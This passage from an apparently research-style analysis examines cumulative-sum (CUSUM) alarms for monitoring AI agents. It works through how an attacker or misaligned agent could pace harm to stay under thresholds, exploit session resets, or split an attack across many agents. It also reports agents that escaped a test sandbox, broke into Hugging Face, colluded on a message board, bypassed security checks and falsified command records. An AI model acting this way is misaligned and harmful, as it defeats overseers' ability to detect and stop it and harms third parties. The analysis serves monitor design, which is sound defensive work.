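where the first term comes from the individual scores and the second from the covariance of every pair. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation of the sum gives the strength of the evidence:

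μ√n / (σ√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If ρ is zero, this grows with the square root of n. If ρ is positive, it levels off at μ/(σ√ρ). The table shows the result in standard deviations for μ = 0.3σ:

| Steps | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 9.49 | 1.33 |
| Ceiling | none | 1.34 |

With a correlation of 0.05 between steps, even an endless trajectory provides no more evidence than 20 independent steps. A test with a 5% false-alarm probability would catch the misbehaviour 38% of the time if it shifts the test statistic by 1.34 standard deviations, compared with 91% for a shift of 3.0.

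The correlation affects CUSUM as though each trajectory's scores were shifted by a fixed amount, which varies between trajectories with a standard deviation of about 0.22σ. If κ is 0.15σ above the normal average, halfway to the average under misbehaviour, then about a quarter of harmless trajectories have an average score above κ, and in those S keeps climbing until the alarm fires. Raising h only postpones these false alarms. To limit them to 1% of harmless trajectories, κ would have to be 0.52σ above the normal average, and S would then tend to climb in only 16% of the trajectories with misbehaviour. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with an instrument that reads 1% high for every batch.

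The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. Correlated errors could explain the repeated suspicions in Zhang and colleagues' results, but runs with more audited actions would also collect more suspicious verdicts. An operator could estimate ρ by running the monitor on many harmless 100-step trajectories. The trajectories' average scores should have a standard deviation of 0.1σ if the errors are independent, and 0.24σ if their correlation is 0.05.

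Subtracting the average score from the start of the same trajectory can remove the offset, but the noise in that average sets a new ceiling. For μ = 0.3σ, a baseline of 20 clean steps gives a ceiling of 1.38 standard deviations, hardly better than before, while 100 clean steps give 3.08. This can work against a hijacking that comes late in a long task, but not against an agent that has misbehaved steadily since its first action.

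Baselines for each kind of task don't need a clean start. If the kind of task explains half the variance in the offsets, correcting for it raises the ceiling from 1.34 to 1.90. A similar correction in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' activation monitor suggests the benefit can be large.

Using several monitors could also help. Averaging the scores of three equally good monitors raises the ceiling to 2.32 if their offsets are uncorrelated, but only to 1.64 if the offsets have a correlation of 0.5. Three copies of one language model with slightly different prompts would probably share many mistakes, so an operator would do better to combine different kinds of monitor, such as a language model, an activation monitor and a check of outcomes.

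### When one action is the whole harm

A tank takes minutes to overflow, and someone diverting plutonium in small amounts needs months. But an AI agent can delete a database or publish a private key in one step, so an attacker who needs only that step has no reason to spread the misbehaviour over time.

Some attacks in AgentDrift are close to this case. In a delayed attack, the agent reads the injected instruction, continues its task for a while, takes one harmful step and then returns to normal. The simple classifier caught 23.1% of these. It caught 8.2% of attacks in which the agent took one or two harmful steps straight after the injection and then recovered, and 88.0% of those in which the agent served the attacker until the end. In the first two kinds of attack, an alarm that adds up the scores of harmful steps has at most two scores to add.

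CUSUM also allows a larger single step than a stateless alarm does. With κ = 0.5 and h = 5, a first score can reach 5.5 without raising an alarm, compared with 3.07 for a stateless alarm with the same false-alarm rate. Neither prevents the harm if it scores the action after the agent has taken it. The operator therefore has to limit single actions beforehand, for example by withholding permissions, capping payments or requiring approval. Backups can make a deletion reversible. Replacing a leaked key prevents later misuse, but someone may already have used it.

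*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) provides some evidence for this order of priorities. The study simulates networks of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and aren't language models. A CUSUM monitors measures such as the inequality of their rewards. When it fires, the system can penalise the agents it identifies as responsible or patch their policies to block forbidden actions.

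In a game with ten agents sharing a resource, the violation rate was 0.520 without this system and 0.411 with it. The rate stayed at 0.520 with CUSUM alone and with CUSUM plus penalties. With patches but no penalties, it was 0.411, so the whole improvement came from restricting what agents could do. A fixed limit on each request, in force from the start, reduced violations to zero by construction and slightly increased the agents' total reward. That limit was easy to write because the game defines exactly which requests are violations.

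When no simple rule separates harmful actions from legitimate ones, a monitor can check each action before it runs. Zhang and colleagues tried this on recordings of two simulated systems. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed under the pretext of routine maintenance. Their auditor flagged all ten attacks on each system, either at the key request or at the destructive command, and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs of each.

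Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%. The harmless runs were also an easy test, because they contained almost nothing that called for an audit. A maintenance agent with legitimate reasons to delete data would be much harder to judge.

These checks still need a memory, but they use it to interpret the next action. Sending a file may be harmless unless the agent has just copied passwords into it. In one attack used to test ShadowMem, the user leads the agent through a chain of tool calls that look harmless until the last one does the damage. ShadowMem reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.3%. Wang and colleagues assume a single malicious action, such as deleting a critical file, so the defence is well suited to this kind of harm.

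Checking every action with a language model is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues use simple rules to choose which actions it examines, for example when an agent sends data out after reading something sensitive. This reduced the average number of audits from 8.15 to 2.33 per run, but it also lowered the detection rate from 81.5% to 72.8%. The rules missed a software upgrade, as well as two browser clicks that the log identified only by number. Operators can't limit dangerous actions if their records don't show what those actions do.

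Limits on single actions also give a cumulative alarm more observations to add up. If an agent can pay at most 100 units at a time, a thief who wants 10,000 has to make at least 100 payments. Pacing then matters again, as it does when an attacker leaks a database a few records at a time.

### Records that restart

A water plant produces one continuous stream of readings, but a chatbot or coding agent may start each conversation or task with an empty record. A monitor that does the same resets S to zero each time.

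Every restart gives the attacker another opening burst. In the earlier example with κ = 0.5 and h = 5, an attacker who sets the scores exactly can total 505 over 1,000 steps without an alarm. If S restarts every ten steps, the attacker can total 10 in each session, or 1,000 altogether. With κ = 0 and h = 29.5, the same restarts raise the limit a hundredfold, from 29.5 to 2,950.

Short sessions also produce fewer false alarms, so the operator can lower h and recover some of the loss. The ten-step block alarm gives an idea of how much, because it also restarts every ten steps. It allowed 728 at the same false-alarm rate as the continuous CUSUM.

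The obvious remedy is to carry S over between sessions, but the operator then has to decide which sessions belong together. Keeping one total per user works against a user who spreads an attack over many conversations, unless that user opens new accounts. It does little against a malicious web page that hijacks many people's agents once each. Keeping a total for each web page or other source that the agents read would work better against that attack.

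A misaligned model may misbehave in every session, which is a reason to pool the scores from all of them. Suppose an operator adds the scores of 100 simultaneous sessions, each with independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10. A model that raises every score by 1 raises the sum by 100, ten times the noise. A single hijacked session that raises its own score by 1 raises the sum by only a tenth of the noise, which is easy to miss. An operator who worries about both needs an alarm on the pooled score and a separate alarm on each session.

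Pooling trajectories also raises the limit that correlated errors place on the evidence. If the monitor's offset varies independently between trajectories, five very long trajectories together provide 3.0 standard deviations of evidence, compared with 1.34 from one. But if the monitor consistently gives one version of a model higher scores, it will do so in all five, and pooling won't cancel that error.

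### Proposals to use CUSUM on AI models

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually talks a chatbot into producing harmful content. Before each reply, a small neural network converts the chatbot's internal activations into a risk score r between 0 and 1. CUSUM adds up log(r/(1 − r)), with κ set to the average of this log term in harmless conversations. S starts at zero in every conversation, and conversations in the main dataset last about five turns.

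When S is close to the threshold, SafeDream simulates eight possible continuations with an attacker and eight without one. If S rises much further in the simulated attacks, the alarm fires early. On the main dataset, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the chatbot complied, and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught more attacks (93.8%) and caught them earlier (1.49 turns before compliance, on average), but it also wrongly flagged more harmless conversations (13.8%).

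These settings suit short conversations. Because κ equals the normal average, S does not tend to fall when nothing is wrong, and random fluctuations make it grow roughly with the square root of the number of turns. After 500 harmless turns, S would typically be about ten times as high as after five. An agent that runs for days would need a higher κ.

Yan and colleagues cite the proof that CUSUM is optimal, but that proof requires independent observations. Their scores are not independent, because each one depends on the whole conversation so far and shares most of its input with the previous score. SafeDream also needs refitting for each new chatbot, and they tested it on only one, Qwen2.5-7B.

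The attacks used to test SafeDream came from existing datasets. Some had adapted to a chatbot's replies, but none to SafeDream's alarm. An attacker who knew how the alarm worked could try to keep the scores near κ or start a new conversation every few turns. The results show that CUSUM can help against gradual attacks, but they don't measure how well it works against attackers who pace themselves to avoid the alarm.

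*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) uses CUSUM to monitor a model that keeps learning after deployment. The score is the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after each update, on a fixed set of inputs. Crossing one threshold triggers a day of testing, and crossing a higher one requires human approval. The cumulative sum S carries over from update to update, so new user sessions don't reset it.

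In a test on a toy classifier with 24 parameters, the alarm never went off during 150 honest streams of 5,000 updates each. It detected hidden changes of three sizes after 7, 1 and 0 updates. The changes continued at a constant rate regardless of the alarm.

Pacing is especially effective against this score. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, and in Nagaraj's measurements, a change a tenth as large scored about a hundredth as much. If the model's owner splits a change into n equal steps, each step scores 1/n² of what the whole change would, so the scores add up to only 1/n of it. A change that would score 0.48 all at once scores 0.000048 in each of 100 steps. That is about the value of κ in the test, so S would stay near zero. (This assumes that the owner controls each update exactly.)

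Nagaraj notes that the sum of these scores doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its original state. Another of the paper's checks compares the current model with the version that reviewers approved, so splitting a change into small steps doesn't reduce its total effect on the comparison. This check works only if the owner doesn't know which inputs the reviewers use, and it still can't detect a sufficiently small total change. Nagaraj also simulates attacks designed to hide updates, but acknowledges that they were not optimised against the defences and may not be the strongest possible.

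Alqithami's threat model includes agents that know the CUSUM threshold and try to stay just below it. Alqithami reports a median detection delay of 71 steps for adversarial agents, but no separate result for agents that pace themselves this way. ShadowMem was tested against attackers who watched the agent's actions and changed their approach but had no access to the defence. Zhang and colleagues leave the study of attackers who know about the monitor to future work.

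## Which assumptions about the attacker do not carry over to AI agents

The attacker in most of the plant studies knows the alarm's settings, chooses every score exactly, can wait as long as necessary and can measure the harm it does. A designer who wants a limit that holds against any attacker has good reason to assume all this. But an outsider who hijacks an AI agent usually has few of these advantages, and a misaligned agent has some of them only partly.

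### What the attacker knows

An outsider who plants an instruction in a web page usually can't see the monitor, its settings or its scores. The outsider may find out whether the attack worked, but can't tell from a failure whether an alarm fired or the agent ignored the instruction.

A misaligned agent is better placed to learn about its monitor. It may have read about the monitor in training data or in files it finds during a task, and it notices when something blocks its actions. But it can also be badly wrong about the monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates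 AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They didn't rely on this shortcut, because a paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.

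The mistake kept the agents from one form of cheating but led them to do something worse. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Uncertainty about a check can make an agent cautious, but it can also give the agent a reason to investigate the check.

### A safety margin for an unknown score

Even an agent that knows κ and h can't hold its score at κ unless it can predict the score. An attacker in a plant can often work out the alarm's state by eavesdropping on the sensors. But when the monitor is a language model, its rating of an action depends on the model, its prompt and the rest of the transcript, so an agent without access to the monitor has to guess the rating.

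Suppose CUSUM has κ = 0.5 and, as before, x units of harm in a step add x to the score. The monitor also adds the same offset to every score in a run, because it finds some tasks more suspicious than others. The agent doesn't know this offset, which varies between runs along a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Leave out the noise in individual steps and the opening burst that h allows. The alarm then stays silent only if x plus the offset is at most 0.5, and an agent that accepts a 5% risk of an alarm has to choose

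x = 0.5 − 1.645s.

With s = 0.2, x is 0.17, about a third of what the agent could do if it knew that the offset was zero. A bolder agent could instead choose the x with the highest average payoff. The table gives the average harm over 1,000 steps for both, counting a run that sets off the alarm as zero:

| Uncertainty s | Harm at a 5% risk | Harm with the best gamble | Risk in the best gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
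| 0.1 | 319 | 337 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 162 | 277 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 255 | 42% |

Without any uncertainty, the agent could do 500. At s = 0.3, the cautious agent does almost nothing, because even an honest run has nearly a 5% chance of an offset above κ. An operator would probably find that too many false alarms. Raising κ to 0.70 would cut them to 1% of honest runs, and the cautious agent could then do 196. With the same κ, an agent that could predict the offset would do about 700. The offsets that force the operator to raise κ therefore also limit an agent that can't predict them.

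Agents can reduce this uncertainty by working together. In the ExploitGym runs, an agent stopped when it submitted its answer, so it could never see the scorer run. Some agents left behind scripts that posted information about the scorer to a shared message board. One script captured the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this information to plan further attempts.

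### Time and a measurable goal

A plant operator who diverts plutonium can plan a year ahead, but a hijacked agent normally has only until its task ends. A misaligned agent may not know when its run will end. Early on July 12, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them.

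An agent that expects interruptions gains less from pacing. Suppose it can do 0.5 units of harm per step undetected, but each step has a 1% chance of being its last. On average, it lasts 100 steps and does 50 units of harm, compared with 500 if it could count on 1,000 steps. A single large action early in the run may do more harm, even if it sets off the alarm.

The goal may also be hard to measure. Urbina and colleagues could plot the deviation in a tank's water level because everyone agrees that an overflow is harmful. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators had the agents' written reasoning but still described the agents' aims differently. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged that about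 60 mainly wanted to understand or obtain the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate.

Many of the agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help them. An attacker that can't estimate what each step is worth can't calculate its best pace. The operator has a related problem, because the threshold games in particular require it to put a value on what the attacker wants.

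### What a stopped agent costs the attacker

In those games, an attacker that would lose a lot if detected keeps its attack small. But an outsider who hijacks someone else's agent may lose nothing when the operator stops that agent, because the text the outsider planted is still there for the next agent to read.

The operator can penalise the attacker by acting against the source of the text. Suppose a web page can hijack 1,000 agents one after another, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. If the operator stops only the agents that set off alarms, about 950 attacks succeed. If the operator blocks the page for every agent after the first alarm, an average of 19 succeed. The attacker then has a reason to keep each agent's chance of setting off an alarm low. But if all 1,000 agents read the page at once, the block comes too late.

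The threat of being stopped deters a misaligned agent only if it cares about finishing its own run. Wijk and colleagues describe some ExploitGym agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left. They also pressured agents that expected the scorer to reject them anyway, since those agents believed they had little to lose.

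Other agents did weigh the cost to themselves. The agent that first proposed leaving scripts to observe the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its result outweighed the likely benefit. These agents were risking a failed task, not responding to an alarm, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about deterrence. It does suggest that threatening to end one run may have little effect on a group of agents with a common goal.

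### One attack split across many agents

An attacker with many agents can make each one's share of the harm very small. Suppose m agents each raise their average score by μ for n steps, and every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. One agent's total rises by nμ, while noise moves it by about σ√n, so the evidence against that agent is

μ√n / σ standard deviations.

The sum over all the agents rises by mnμ, while noise moves it by about σ√(mn), so the pooled evidence is

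μ√(mn) / σ.

With 100 agents, 100 steps and μ = 0.05σ, the evidence is 0.5 standard deviations for each agent and 5 for the pool. A test with a 5% false-alarm probability would catch a given agent only 13% of the time, but the same test on the pooled sum would almost never miss the attack.

Pooling scores across agents also limits the total harm. Suppose σ = 1 and the attacker wants to keep the evidence the operator sees at one standard deviation. If the operator examines each agent separately, the attacker can do 10 units of harm per agent, or 1,000 across 100 agents. The limit for the whole group falls to 100 if the operator pools the scores. With pooling, hidden harm grows with the square root of the number of agents, just as hidden traffic grew with the square root of the number of homes in the denial-of-service study.

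To add up the scores, the operator needs a monitor that scores every agent on the same scale and a common baseline accurate to about 0.01σ. Estimating that baseline takes about 10,000 clean steps from similar tasks.

The monitor's errors must also be nearly uncorrelated between agents, since pooling can't cancel errors the agents share. If every pair of agents' totals has a correlation of 0.05, the pooled evidence in the example falls from 5 to 2.05 standard deviations, and the test catches the attack 66% of the time. Adding more agents could not raise the evidence above 2.24 standard deviations.

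The operator also has to decide which agents to pool. If the 100 misbehaving agents are among 10,000 and the operator adds up all the scores, the evidence falls to 0.5 standard deviations, the same as for one agent alone. Grouping agents by the resources they use could reduce this dilution. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board, which they had improvised on an internal server meant to supply software packages. An operator monitoring activity on that server could have identified this group without knowing in advance which agents were cooperating.

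*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that defences against one bad agent may not work against several. It tested a monitor that judges each action separately and a guardian agent that also considers earlier actions. In a coding scenario, these defences cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points, but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. None of the four kinds of defence compared in the paper kept a running total pooled across agents, so it is unclear how much pooling would have helped.

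### Signs of pacing in the incidents of 2026

The two August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face break-in describe persistence and large numbers of agents acting at once, but neither describes an agent pacing itself to stay below an alarm threshold. Over about five days, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. When one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours. In an earlier test, agents used the package server so heavily that it went down on July 4, which led staff to investigate.

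Persistence gave the agents more chances to misbehave. OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. An agent that keeps looking for ways around an impossible task would tend to raise a cumulative alarm's total, if the monitor scores those attempts highly.

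OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* also emphasises persistence. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed and paused access. It restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole trajectories and making other changes. The post's summary does not mention pacing.

The Hugging Face agents did try to avoid detection in other ways. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often worked around automated security checks, but usually only those that blocked their next step. In at least 96 transcripts, agents made the record of a command or its output differ from what had happened. The cases the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the task scorer. Altering records resembles the false sensor readings in a plant more than pacing, because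 it corrupts the information a monitor receives.

Two signs of restraint come closer to pacing, but neither shows an agent adjusting its behaviour to an alarm's running total. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board because widespread use might lead someone to fix the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, thought the agent was exploring what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

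Formulas for detection delay count only the time until an alarm, but much of the delay in this case came after alarms had fired. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 5 and 6 after the outage, and agents then found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

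OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning and sequences of actions more widely. It estimates in hindsight that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the agents involved had no reason to adapt to this system.

The lack of observed pacing is weak evidence that such agents wouldn't do it. Wijk and colleagues obtained most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so they would probably not have found an agent that worked slowly and alone. They also relied on AI systems to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, and they acknowledge that their scans could have missed more sophisticated concealment. Neither report describes a cumulative alarm that the agents knew about, so the agents may have had no threshold to stay below.
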